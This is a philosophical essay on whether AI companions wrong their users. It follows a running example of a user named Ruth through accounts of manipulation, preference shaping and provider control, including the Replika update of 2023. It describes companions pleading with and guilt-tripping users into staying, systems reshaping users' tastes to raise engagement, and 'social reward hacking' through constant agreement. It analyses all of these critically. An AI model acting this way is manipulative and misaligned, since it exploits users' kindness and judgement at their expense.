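The definition also covers much behavior that seems innocent. A man who dresses up for a first date may not care whether his jacket gives anyone a reason to like him. This is not a problem for Klenk, because he does not think manipulation is wrong by definition. He suspects, for instance, that parents often manipulate small children permissibly.

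Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, a chapter of his book on the subject, gives up on definitions of this kind and treats manipulation as a cluster concept, one with a set of typical features, none of which is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these features, which include getting into a person's head, exploiting her psychological vulnerabilities, not being transparent, having effects she does not want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. The features are connected by the image of operating a person like a machine.

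The plea influences Ruth's thinking and exploits her kindness, and she did not want to stay up. But it is fairly transparent, and after a year she probably expects it. On Cohen's account, this makes it a good but imperfect example of manipulation, which has no sharp boundary.

The verdicts change if Ruth reacts differently:

| Manipulation as | She believes the plea and stays out of pity | She knows better, feels guilty and stays | She laughs and logs off |
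|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | At most a failed attempt | At most a failed attempt |
| Trickery | Yes | Yes | An attempt |
| Pressure | Probably | Yes, if mild pressure is enough | Hardly |
| An induced mistake | Yes | Yes | An attempt |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes, because her reaction is irrelevant |
| A cluster of features | A clear case | A fairly clear case | A weaker case |

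The middle column matters most in practice because it covers people who know their companion is software and are fond of it anyway. If manipulation has to be hidden, a provider could avoid the charge by posting a notice that the companion may beg people to stay. On most of the other accounts, the notice would make little difference because guilt works even on people who have read it. These accounts are more convincing, since a father who announced that he was about to guilt-trip his daughter would still be manipulating her.

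### Software without intentions

Philosophers made most of these definitions for people, who have purposes. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) repeats an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron, in which someone apologises for manipulating a friend but says he didn't mean to and hadn't realised he was doing it. The apology sounds odd because people normally think of manipulation as deliberate. Yet it is doubtful that a language model has purposes in this sense, and quite possibly nobody at the company wrote the plea.

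A companion app's plea for the user to stay could have come about in several ways. A designer may have instructed the model to be clingy. The model may have learned from novels and online chat that lovers talk like this when they part. Or the provider may have trained or tested the model on how long people stay, and pleading kept them longer. Records of what the apps say cannot show which of these happened, and a designer clearly intended something like the plea only in the first case.

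One response is that manipulation requires an intention, but this would allow a provider to escape the charge by letting a machine say what its staff would be ashamed to write.

Another argument is that manipulation doesn't need a conscious intention. In Kate Manne's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and this is plausibly manipulative even though Joan never consciously meant it. But Joan presumably has motives she is hiding from herself, and it is unclear whether software has motives at all.

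Pepp and colleagues suggest that machines can manipulate in a looser sense of the word, and Sven Nyholm writes of "manipulation-like" influence. This broader usage may be right, but it leaves open who, if anyone, is to blame.

A better answer places the fault with the people who made the product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea that an algorithm is manipulative when its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing people manipulatively. This fits well with Klenk's definition, since indifference doesn't require a plan. If a man lets an untrained dog loose in a park and it bites a child, we can blame him without establishing what the dog intended.

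*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* makes the related proposal that we ask whether an influence was accidental rather than whether anyone intended it. A plea's influence is not accidental if the plea was kept after testing because it keeps people talking.

The people responsible for manipulation may be hard to identify. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, summarise an argument by Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt that manipulation produced by maximising engagement emerges from a whole system and cannot be traced to any one person's intentions. This is probably true of many companion apps, where one team chooses the engagement target, another trains the model and a third reads the results. But it excuses individual engineers more than it excuses the company, since companies routinely answer for things that no single employee intended, such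 as a pipeline leak.

Another approach starts with what happened to the user. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. He imagines *Othello* with Iago as a cyborg. Othello's jealousy would be just as much the product of manipulation, whatever was going on inside Iago, if anything. This seems right about Othello, but we still have to say what the injustice is, and for Ruth that means first explaining what was wrong with the plea.

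The provider cannot always be blamed for indifference. A company that tests its companion for pleas and removes the ones it finds, but misses one, has not been indifferent and probably has not manipulated anybody. Blame is harder to assign when users write the characters. If someone writes a jealous boyfriend for other users to pick from a menu, the writer, the provider that promotes the character and the user who picks him all have a part in what he says when that user leaves.

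### Why manipulation might be wrong

If "manipulation" meant wrongful influence, calling the plea manipulative would condemn it without giving a reason. Allen Wood made this point, and most philosophers agree that the definition should leave open whether manipulation is wrong.

Few think that manipulation is always wrong on balance. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's feelings to find a bomb has probably done the right thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron has defended a more moderate position, on which there is a presumption against manipulation that some settings cancel altogether, as when a playwright makes an audience cry or a footballer feints to fool a defender. On this view, when nothing cancels the presumption, manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one respect, though other considerations may outweigh it.

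Harm is the simplest explanation of what is wrong with manipulation, and it does make manipulation worse, but it can't be the whole explanation. Ruth loses forty minutes' sleep, and money too if her app charges for messages. But if she had had a terrible day and the extra conversation cheered her up, many people would still object to the plea, just as they would if it had led her to phone her sister.

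Susser and colleagues place the wrong in how Ruth decides. They argue that manipulation, even when kindly meant, damages autonomy because it can lead people to pursue ends they have not chosen, and for reasons that are not their own. They imagine someone who has struggled against a bad habit all his life and wakes up one day to find it gone. He would be glad, but also confused and suspicious, because he could no longer make sense of himself. This account explains the wrong of hidden influence very well, but it fits the plea less well because Ruth knows exactly why she stayed up.

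Manipulation can also protect autonomy. Suppose a woman has firmly decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend keeps her away by making her feel guilty. The friend has helped her keep to her own decision, but it would have been better to help without the guilt. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy can reply that the friend undermined the woman's autonomy briefly but protected it in the long run. That reply is reasonable, though it makes the wrong seem rather small.

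Massimo Renzo's explanation suits companions better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a manipulator uses a person's ability to respond to reasons against her, rather than switching it off. Someone else's distress is a good reason to stay, and Ruth responds to it. The plea would not work if she were selfish. Kant held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. He also thought the capacity to act on reasons was central to a person's humanity, and here somebody is using Ruth's to make a session longer.

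Renzo thinks manipulation has to be intentional, so the plea would not count if nobody intended it. However, a provider can use something it did not set out to create. Once the provider learns that the plea keeps people talking and leaves it in for that reason, the provider is using Ruth's kindness on purpose.

Sophie Gibert, by contrast, argues that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation, but only when it infringes some other right. The plea might infringe a right not to be deceived, because nothing in the app needs Ruth.

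Suppose the company rewrites the plea so that the companion admits it is software and feels nothing, but asks Ruth, every time she tries to leave, to imagine how lonely it would be if it had feelings. The companion no longer deceives her, but it still nags her and plays on her kindness. Gibert would have to either name a right that the new plea infringes, one that people have reason to believe in anyway, or accept that the plea does Ruth no wrong. It is not obvious what that right would be.

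### Love, tact and the word itself

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the wrong in manipulation has little to do with autonomy, because manipulators rely on a person's choice rather than taking it away. Ruth was as free to close the app after the plea as she was before it. Buss also denied that people who govern their own lives would want to live without manipulation. She thought much of it was harmless or even valuable. Her main example was romance, which often involves a good deal of artful behaviour and may require it.

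The first part of her argument relies on a thin idea of autonomy. A traveller with a false map chooses every turn herself but still doesn't get where she meant to go. Ruth had decided to go to bed, and the plea made it harder for her to do so. Her ability to resist shows only that nobody coerced her.

The point about romance is harder to answer. Some courtship is not manipulation, and Barnhill thinks that asking someone out flirtatiously need not be. But she also discusses a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow that fits Buss's argument well. A husband is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife appears in a see-through nightie. He accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying, and she admits it at once. Rudinow and Barnhill both think this is manipulation, but it is hard to feel much indignation about it. A critic of companions has to explain why a companion's plea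 to stay is worse than what the wife does, since both play on a weakness to keep a person from leaving.

Cohen's *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* goes further than Buss. It argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation, and that manipulation as such is therefore not even pro tanto wrong. Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. People remember villains like Iago and overlook benign cases, such as a host who flatters a nervous guest until he relaxes. Cohen thinks this sort of manipulation eases social life, which could hardly do without it.

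This disagreement is partly about what "manipulation" means. Cohen's definition covers much that most people would call tact, and the more harmless behaviour a definition covers, the weaker a criticism it is to call something manipulation. Someone with a narrower definition can keep the presumption against manipulation without blaming the host.

Still, Cohen's argument shows that a critic must do more than call the plea manipulative, though admitting this does little to weaken her case. According to Jongepier and Klenk, Barnhill suggests in later work that people who call an online influence manipulative should work out what worries them about it and whether that feature is a problem. The plea's worrying features are a pretended need, guilt that Ruth does not deserve, and timing that catches her just after she has said she wants to go, and Cohen's defence of tact excuses none of them.

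### When a product does the charming

Jones's wife and the companion differ partly in who benefits. She wants his company, and he knows it. The companion gains nothing from Ruth's company, and the business that does gain is not part of the conversation. Patricia Greenspan has suggested that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, which vary from one relationship to another. A wife may tease her husband out of a poker game, but it would be unacceptable for a shop assistant to try the same thing on a customer at closing time. The provider is more like the shop assistant.

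Married people can also use the same tactic on each other. Jones can sulk next week when his wife wants to go out, and each of them risks annoying the other. Ruth cannot make her companion feel guilty, and it does not need sleep.

A provider can also learn which replies to a goodbye keep users talking. Susser and colleagues argue that digital products suit manipulation because they record people's weaknesses and adjust to them automatically. For example, Uber showed drivers who were trying to leave the app how close they were to an earnings goal. A companion app can detect a goodbye just as easily. Jones's wife can try things on only one husband during one evening, but a large provider can compare what happens after each reply across millions of goodbyes and keep whatever works.

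In some ways an AI companion is less worrying than a human partner. It can't cry in front of the neighbours, stop paying the rent or turn Ruth's family against her, and she can end the conversation by putting her phone away. If manipulation is wrong mainly because of the pressure it puts on people, a human partner who begs is often worse than a companion that does.

A provider might also say that its companion has to reply somehow, and that any reply will affect Ruth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes to how people meet a choice, with a story about a crowded train. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but a man who uses the crush to bump a rival out of the door and make him late for a job interview cannot blame the crowd. The companion could also give a harmless reply. For comparison, De Freitas and colleagues had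 Jessie wish some people a calm and peaceful day.

Charm is not manipulative in itself. In Barnhill's example, a woman who bakes cookies before showing buyers round her house is manipulating them, because the smell is a poor reason to buy a house. A bakery worker who puts warm cookies by an open window is not manipulating anyone, because the smell is a good reason to buy cookies. Ruth pays for good company, so a companion that keeps her up by being funny is like the bakery worker. If it used the same warmth to recommend a mattress because an advertiser had paid, it would be more like the woman selling her house.

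This leaves the manipulation view with few grounds for objecting to a companion that never begs or pretends, and that keeps Ruth up until two every morning only because she likes talking to it more than to anyone she knows.

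## The case from preference shaping

Even if an AI companion never begs or pretends, a year of using it can make Ruth find her friends hard work. Proponents of the preference-shaping view think this change may wrong her, even if nobody could identify a message that did.

Ruth decides how to spend her evenings, whom to call and what to give up based on what she wants. If a company changes what she wants for its own benefit and doesn't care whether the change is good for her, it gains a say in all these decisions without her permission. Her happiness with the company would usually be evidence that it treats her well, but the change makes that evidence unreliable.

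Suppose Ruth gives the app five stars after using it for a year. It may have improved her life, or it may have changed her idea of a good evening. She would give it five stars in either case, so her rating is little help in deciding which happened, though it is some evidence that she isn't miserable. A bad rating would be more informative, because a companion she dislikes even after a year of getting used to it is probably doing her no good.

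The companion can change Ruth's preferences without tricking her. It learns which subjects she enjoys and drops the rest, so her friends, who want to talk about their own children, seem less enjoyable by comparison. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a loop in which a chatbot offers possibilities, the user takes up some of them, and the range gradually narrows, often without the user noticing. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (2026) provides some experimental support for this worry, since people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time.

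### Ten evenings

Suppose Ruth values an evening with friends at 10 and an evening with her AI companion at 6. Once the companion has shaped her wants, she values an evening with friends at 4 and an evening with the companion at 12. She has ten evenings to fill. Her wants stay the same if she spends all ten with friends, but change immediately if she spends them all with the companion.

| Preferences used to score the evenings | Ten evenings out | Ten evenings in |
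|---|---|---|
| Her old ones | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Her new ones | 10 × 4 = 40 | 10 × 12 = 120 |
| The ones she has at the time | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × 12 = 120 |

Staying in is better by Ruth's new preferences and worse by her old ones. It is also better when each evening is judged by the preferences she has at the time, which means using her old preferences for the evenings out and her new ones for the evenings in. The evenings are the same in every row, so whether the companion has made Ruth better or worse off depends on which preferences are used to judge them.

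Scoring each evening by the preferences Ruth has at the time gives the company credit for changing her, though it may look fairest because it reflects how she actually feels. By her old tastes, ten evenings with the company's product were worth only 60 points. This way of scoring is also valid only if 12 points from the new Ruth and 10 from the old one measure the same thing. If the companion has only made her score more generously, the extra 20 points don't reflect any real gain.

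We can't tell from the numbers alone whether Ruth's old or new preferences should count. A critic might prefer the old ones because she had them before the company could interfere. But suppose the friends are people she gets drunk with, and she has taken up an evening class in Italian instead of a companion. With the same numbers as before, she used to prefer the pub by 10 to 6 and now prefers the class by 12 to 4. Most people would be pleased for her and would think her new preferences the better guide.

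### How to score someone who changes

Computer scientists ran into this problem when they tried to define what it means for an AI to do what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes it, and later work builds on that formalization.

The analysis begins with a standard model called a Markov decision process. At each step, a system is in some state *s* and takes an action *a*, which leads with some probability to a new state *s′*. A reward function R(*s*, *a*, *s′*), which never changes in this model, scores the step by how much the person wants it. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total score.

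Carroll and colleagues model a person whose preferences can change. They write θ for her state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and give each θ its own reward function R<sub>θ</sub>. An action can alter θ as well as the state of the world, so the system can raise its score either by giving the person what she wants or by changing what she wants. They call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Ruth's evenings are normatively ambiguous because her old and new preferences favour different policies.

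They then compared eight objectives that a designer might give the system:

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's, as she is at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's, as she is at the end | Leaves the system free to change her |
| Initial reward | The person's, as she was at the start | Can lock her into her old wants |
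| Natural shifts reward | The person's, as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her to do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the system may not alter how her wants develop | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's, as she is now, looking one step ahead | Can still influence her, and makes the system less capable |
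| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind she could reach | Often permits only doing nothing |

In Ruth's case, initial reward gives 100 for going out and 60 for staying in. Real-time reward and final reward both give 100 for going out and 120 for staying in. Final reward scores each plan by Ruth's preferences at the end of it, and after ten evenings out she still likes going out.

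Carroll and colleagues proved that real-time reward encourages shaping in simple cases, where a person has two possible sets of wants and the change cannot be undone. If the person would score higher on average after the change than she ever could without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by changing her. Ruth meets this condition because she would score 12 a night after the change instead of 10.

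How far ahead a system must plan to have a reason to shape Ruth's tastes depends on how long the shaping takes. Suppose it takes thirty evenings, during which Ruth still scores each evening in at 6. The system loses 4 points a night compared with letting her go out, or 120 in all. After that it gains 2 points a night and breaks even on the ninetieth evening. A system that plans a year ahead would therefore shape her tastes, while one that plans only a week ahead would leave them alone. Planning less far ahead isn't a general cure, however. Clickbait attracts clicks at once and loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

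Sticking to the person's original wants can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot built to serve his initial wants would keep encouraging that thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question it. In another example, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

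Carroll and colleagues argue that current training methods already implicitly favor some of these objectives over others. A recommender system that learns from clicks comes closest to real-time reward, because users click according to their tastes at the time. A chatbot that learns from people's ratings of its finished answers is nearer to final reward. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adds that developers usually collect such ratings in single conversations, where relationship-seeking chatbots appeal most. These comparisons are simplified, and the examples are deliberately tiny. The theorem establishes that an incentive exists under certain conditions, but it does not show that any provider's companion acts on it.

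The most cautious of the eight objectives, ParetoUD, allows a system to act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. It would forbid the companion to reshape Ruth's evenings, because the result scores 60 instead of 100 under her old preferences. It might still let the companion talk to her after her friends have gone home, if neither version of Ruth minded. But Carroll and colleagues admit that in many cases doing nothing would be the only option allowed.

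### Limits instead of a single score

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this is much too conservative, because they regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable. They describe preferences as layered, from passing urges to practical goals to a person's sense of who she is and her deepest values. These layers can conflict, and a person forms them partly through the tools she uses. They propose five limits on how a system may change someone, instead of looking for the right score.

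The companion should not set the layers of Ruth's preferences against each other, for example by feeding her wish to chat tonight at the expense of her commitment to being a good friend. It also should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, such as her belief about whether her friends still like her. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. It should limit how far and how fast it changes her wants, compared with how they would have developed otherwise. Finally, she should endorse the whole course of events when she looks back on it.

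The last of these limits does little to protect Ruth, because Kanwal and Tran apply it using the preferences she ends up with. By then the companion has shaped her, and she endorses everything. The limit on the size and speed of change is more promising, but it depends on what the change is compared with. The companion may have changed Ruth much more than a year of evenings alone would have, but no more than a new human friend would have. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline varies with the setting, so that a human tutor might be the standard for educational software. They don't say what the baseline should be elsewhere or how much change is too much, and they acknowledge that these are partly ethical decisions.

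Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that models built for an average user suit hardly anyone, and that adapting to individuals respects their autonomy. Gârbacea grants that this could entrench people's values or make them easier to manipulate, but thinks fixed safety limits can manage the danger. This is a good argument against giving everyone the same companion. However, Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that when a system keeps learning from its users, it is hard to tell whether it has identified their preferences or changed them to match what it offers. A companion that seems to suit its user better every month may therefore have changed what the user wants.

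### Sour grapes

Philosophers have tended to ask how a want came about. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, which a person forms without realising it because other options are out of reach. He contrasted it with character planning, in which someone knows her options are limited and deliberately learns to want what she can have.

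This distinction applies best to a lonelier Ruth, whose friends have moved away and who now says that people are overrated. If she says so only because nobody rings her any more, her contentment is a poor reason to leave her without human company. It would be different if she had thought, "I won't meet many people here, so I had better learn to enjoy this." The original Ruth is harder to classify, because her friends still ring and the companion has added an option rather than removing one. She may develop sour grapes later, once her friends give up on her.

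Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never properly distinguished adaptive preferences from character planning. An unconscious origin can't be enough to make a preference adaptive, because people don't consciously cultivate a desire for sleep either. Nor is it enough that in character planning a person's higher-order desires govern her lower-order ones. Marilyn Friedman described a wife who was brought up to obey, and who therefore wants to be rid of her wish not to wash the dishes. Yet that wish seems more truly hers than her wish to be obedient.

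Colburn proposes that an influence undermines autonomy when it is covert, meaning that it could not explain the person's preference if she knew about it. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes ice cream adverts on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. A viewer who finds out will either think of her own reasons for wanting ice cream or disown the craving. Either way, the advert no longer explains a preference that she sincerely holds.

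Whether Ruth's preference passes this test depends largely on what she believes about her friends. Suppose she thinks they have become dull. Learning that they haven't changed, and that a year of undivided attention has made her impatient, would then undercut her preference. But she may already know this and say she has simply got used to better company. In that case her preference survives the explanation, and the influence is not covert. Colburn treats the absence of covert influence as necessary for an independent preference but leaves open whether it is sufficient, so this doesn't establish that her preference is independent.

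In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) distinguishes the two by their results, and argues that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. If Ruth still says she values friends who tell her the truth, but avoids her own friends because they do, her preferences are incoherent. She could make them coherent by deciding that she no longer cares much about candour, but that would do little to reassure her sister.

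### Would she have resisted?

John Christman tried to build a person's history into the definition of autonomy. Mele (1993) quotes his original conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

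Ruth saw her friends six times in January and had fun, but by June she saw them once and was bored. If a monthly note about how often she saw them and how much she enjoyed it would have led her to put the companion away in March, her desire for it is not autonomous on Christman's test, however much she enjoys it now. This is an advantage over theories that rely on whether she endorses the desire today, but the test is hard to apply because nobody knows what she would have done in March.

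In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) conceded that such hypothetical tests are unreliable, because irrelevant accidents can affect what a person would have done. He also noticed that people can value a trait but dislike how they acquired it. For example, someone might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of their crotchety old teacher.

Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, examines a later version of Christman's test, from 2009. Christman now imagined the person reflecting at length on how the trait arose. She lacks autonomy if she would then feel alienated from the trait, meaning that it could have no place in an acceptable story of her life. Quante objects that this test may be too weak, because it seems to exclude only deep alienation. Ruth could be embarrassed about the past year and wish it had gone differently without being that deeply alienated.

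Under the revised test, the new Ruth must also judge her own history. Christman requires that nothing distort her reflection, and the test depends almost entirely on this condition. It may be hard to meet, since the Elon survey found that some users put such questions to an AI. If Ruth discusses her history with her companion, its replies become part of how she judges its influence on her.

### Asking her beforehand

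One way around this is to judge by what Ruth wanted before she changed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of preference that could help. Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences, much like Frankfurt's desires about desires. Preference-change preferences are about how one's preferences change. Ruth might not mind losing interest in her friends because she had thought about them, but mind very much if a product had made them seem dull.

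Ashton and Franklin argue that a system should use people's preferences about their own tastes to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones, instead of trying to prevent all change. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that brought this about would be making a welcome change. They suggest that a system that could predict its effect on someone's tastes should ask that person first, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see.

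This is the most practical of the tests, because a provider could ask Ruth the question on the day she signs up. But few people have settled views about how their tastes should develop. Even a firm wish can lose its authority, as when a woman who at twenty hoped never to want children wants them at thirty-five. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could try to change the meta-preferences themselves. A companion that spent a month persuading Ruth that solitude was admirable could then get her permission to shape her preferences further.

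### A standard outside her wants

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, rely less on what a person wants at any particular time. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean fitting an AI to human goals while taking account of how the AI and its user change each other socially and emotionally. A designer who aims only to satisfy the user has no fixed goal, because the relationship can change both what she wants and how she judges what she gets.

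"Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment" calls the main danger social reward hacking. In AI research, reward hacking means scoring well on a target in a way that defeats its purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it can clean up the mess. In the social version, an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions to earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, even when this harms the user's long-term psychological well-being. A companion that takes a user's side in every quarrel because agreement earns good ratings might fit this description.

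Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas and connect each with a psychological need. Serving Ruth's immediate wishes may conflict with her need for competence, which includes the ability to change her circumstances as well as tolerate them. A companion that helps her choose may weaken her autonomy if its influence replaces her own judgement. Its company may partly meet her need for connection while making her less able to cope with people who disagree with her. Kirk and colleagues do not say exactly how to settle these conflicts, but a designer can consider these needs as well as Ruth's ratings.

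Needs are a firmer standard than preferences because a companion can change Ruth's tastes more easily than her need for other people. A defender of individual choice will object that this standard lets someone else decide what is good for her. The objection is strong if the theory of needs is used to justify taking her companion away, but weaker if it is used only to criticise the provider. Needs also vary, and some people live happily with very little company.

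### How Ruth comes to see herself

A companion can also change how Ruth sees herself, and so how she judges whether she is living well. People learn who they are partly from others, as Leuenberger notes in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, a summary of the journal article *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026). Someone whose friends laugh at her jokes comes to think she is funny. A companion can have the same effect, and it laughs more readily than friends do.

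Leuenberger sees benefits in this. Talking to a companion can prompt reflection much as a diary does, and users may find it easier to tell a companion about something shameful or traumatic. They can also try out parts of themselves that they would be nervous about showing to other people. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes Character.AI users doing this, acting a role and directing the scene at the same time, and calls the platform a "socio-emotional sandbox". Two participants in the study by Lee and colleagues reported larger changes. One had left a religion, and the other had a better relationship with their spouse.

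The risks come from some of the same features. The companion has only the information Ruth chooses to give it, so it is badly placed to detect when she is deceiving herself. Suppose she describes every row with her sister and it takes her side every time. After fifty rows she may sincerely believe she is a patient woman with an impossible sister, though no single reply contained a lie. Leuenberger also worries that a companion that puts up with cruelty can leave a user thinking such behaviour is tolerable, and that someone used to company that needs no empathy may offer less of it to people.

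These effects make it harder to rely on Ruth's reflection. Most of the tests above depend on whether she can accept what she has become, but the companion has helped shape how she sees herself. Leuenberger recommends letting users adjust how agreeable a companion is. This would help people who suspect that they need contradicting, but they may not be the ones at greatest risk.

### Friends change people too

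Ruth presumably came to like evenings out because her friends did, and they never asked her permission to influence her. Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, observes that without the influence of culture, family and friends we might have no values at all. If the companion wrongs Ruth by changing her wants, her friends seem to have wronged her too, which is absurd. Defenders of the preference-shaping view therefore have to explain how the companion differs from her friends.

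One difference is purpose, since Ruth's friends did not take her out to keep her as a customer. This seems to matter less than what would happen if the change turned out badly. A piano teacher also earns more if her pupils come to love the piano, and nobody thinks she wrongs them. But a decent teacher who saw that the piano was making a child wretched would ease off or speak to the parents. Engagement optimisation has no such check, because it selects for whatever makes Ruth want the companion more, whether or not she is thriving.

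Like manipulation, indifference doesn't require a plan, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. Looking for indifference also gives the right answer about bad friends, since a man who keeps inviting a recovering alcoholic to the pub without caring what happens to him is open to much the same criticism as the provider.

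Scale matters less to Ruth than to everyone else. If changing her tastes is innocent, it does not wrong her just because the company has done the same to a million other people. But a popular companion may shift a whole population's tastes in the same direction, while a friend with odd tastes influences only one circle of people. Scale also gives the provider a better chance than any friend has of finding out what its influence does, and so less excuse for not knowing.

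A change in someone's preferences is less serious if it can be reversed. If Ruth's old tastes would return after two weeks without the companion, she has less to complain about than if they were gone for good. Her friendships may recover more slowly than her tastes, so she could want to go out again and find that nobody invites her. But permanence alone doesn't make a change wrong. Having a child changes what people want more permanently than any app does, and parents don't usually think it wronged them.

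Friends also usually change each other, as Ruth and her friends did, and hers could object when she became tiresome. The companion adapts to her too, perhaps more than any friend would, but only by becoming more to her liking, and it has no interests of its own for her to accommodate. Books and sermons also change people without being changed in return, so one-sidedness can't by itself make an influence wrong. In a relationship, however, it removes a check, because a friend who found Ruth growing selfish would probably tell her.

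Ruth's clearest complaint against the provider is that it is indifferent to how the change affects her, and the other differences mostly make this complaint more serious. Suppose the provider asks its users from time to time whether they still see their friends, and alters the product if the answers get worse. Ruth's new tastes then look much like those of anyone with an absorbing hobby. If the provider measures only how long she stays, she has a complaint, even about evenings she enjoyed. Saying that it never set out to change anyone would be a poor defence for the provider because, as Carroll and colleagues argue, most systems people use will affect their preferences whether or not anybody intends it.

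## Views that look to the provider's power or the worth of the relationship

Suppose Ruth's provider stops the pleas, asks its users whether they still see their friends, and changes the product if fewer say yes. It can still overnight change the way her companion talks, or switch it off. Some philosophers think this power is the main thing wrong with AI companions, even if the provider never abuses it. Others object to the relationship itself, however it began and whoever controls it.

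### Replika in February 2023

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content on the app. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that Luka, the company behind Replika, then tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt back now answered, "let's change the subject". About half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companions.

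One user, quoted in *AI Gossip* (2025), compared the change to being in love when "your partner got a damn lobotomy". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, Luka let people who had signed up before February go back to the earlier version.

De Freitas, Castelo and their co-authors compared posts in Replika's online community before and after the change, and found more signs of mourning and worse mental health afterwards. They think users reacted this way because they believed their original companion was gone, even though the app and account were still there. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a later analysis of 30 such disruptions on various platforms, which found more anxiety, stress and grief in Reddit posts immediately afterwards. People who post about their companions are probably more attached than most,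 so neither result shows how a typical user reacted.

Luka removed a paid feature from Replika after a regulator tried to protect children, so simple greed doesn't explain the case. A defender of choice can object that adults lost an option they wanted, but many users felt that somebody had changed or gone, and didn't describe it as losing an option.

### Who can rewrite the companion

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that philosophers have spent too long asking what the AI is like and should ask who controls it. The provider is a third party to a relationship that seems to involve only the user and the companion. Lange thinks that commitment, confiding and making up after a quarrel presuppose three conditions, which an ordinary friendship meets and a relationship with a companion does not.

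| Condition | Ruth and Anne | Ruth and her companion |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: what each party contributes comes from her, not from an outsider's specifications | Anne's upbringing shaped her, but her jokes and opinions are her own | The provider sets the tone and the limits, and the companion improvises within them |
| Non-control: no outsider can decide or alter at will how either party responds | Anne's boss can set her hours but can't rewrite her personality | The provider can rewrite the companion's personality without asking anyone |
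| Non-substitutability: no outsider can replace either party while the relationship formally continues | If Anne moves away, Ruth has to make a new friend | The provider can put a new model behind the same name and chat history |

Lange claims only that a relationship that fails these conditions can't support the expectations people have of friends and lovers. A relationship can meet the conditions and still not be good.

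One could reply that outsiders control human relationships too. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) compare the provider to parents who hire a nanny and set the terms on which she looks after their child. The important difference, they think, is that caring parents who had to let the nanny go would prepare the child, whereas a provider has no such concern for its users for their own sake. Lange thinks the comparison fails even before we consider the provider's motives. Parents can ask a nanny to be stricter about bedtime, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire somebody else, whereas a provider can change the companion's temperament itself.

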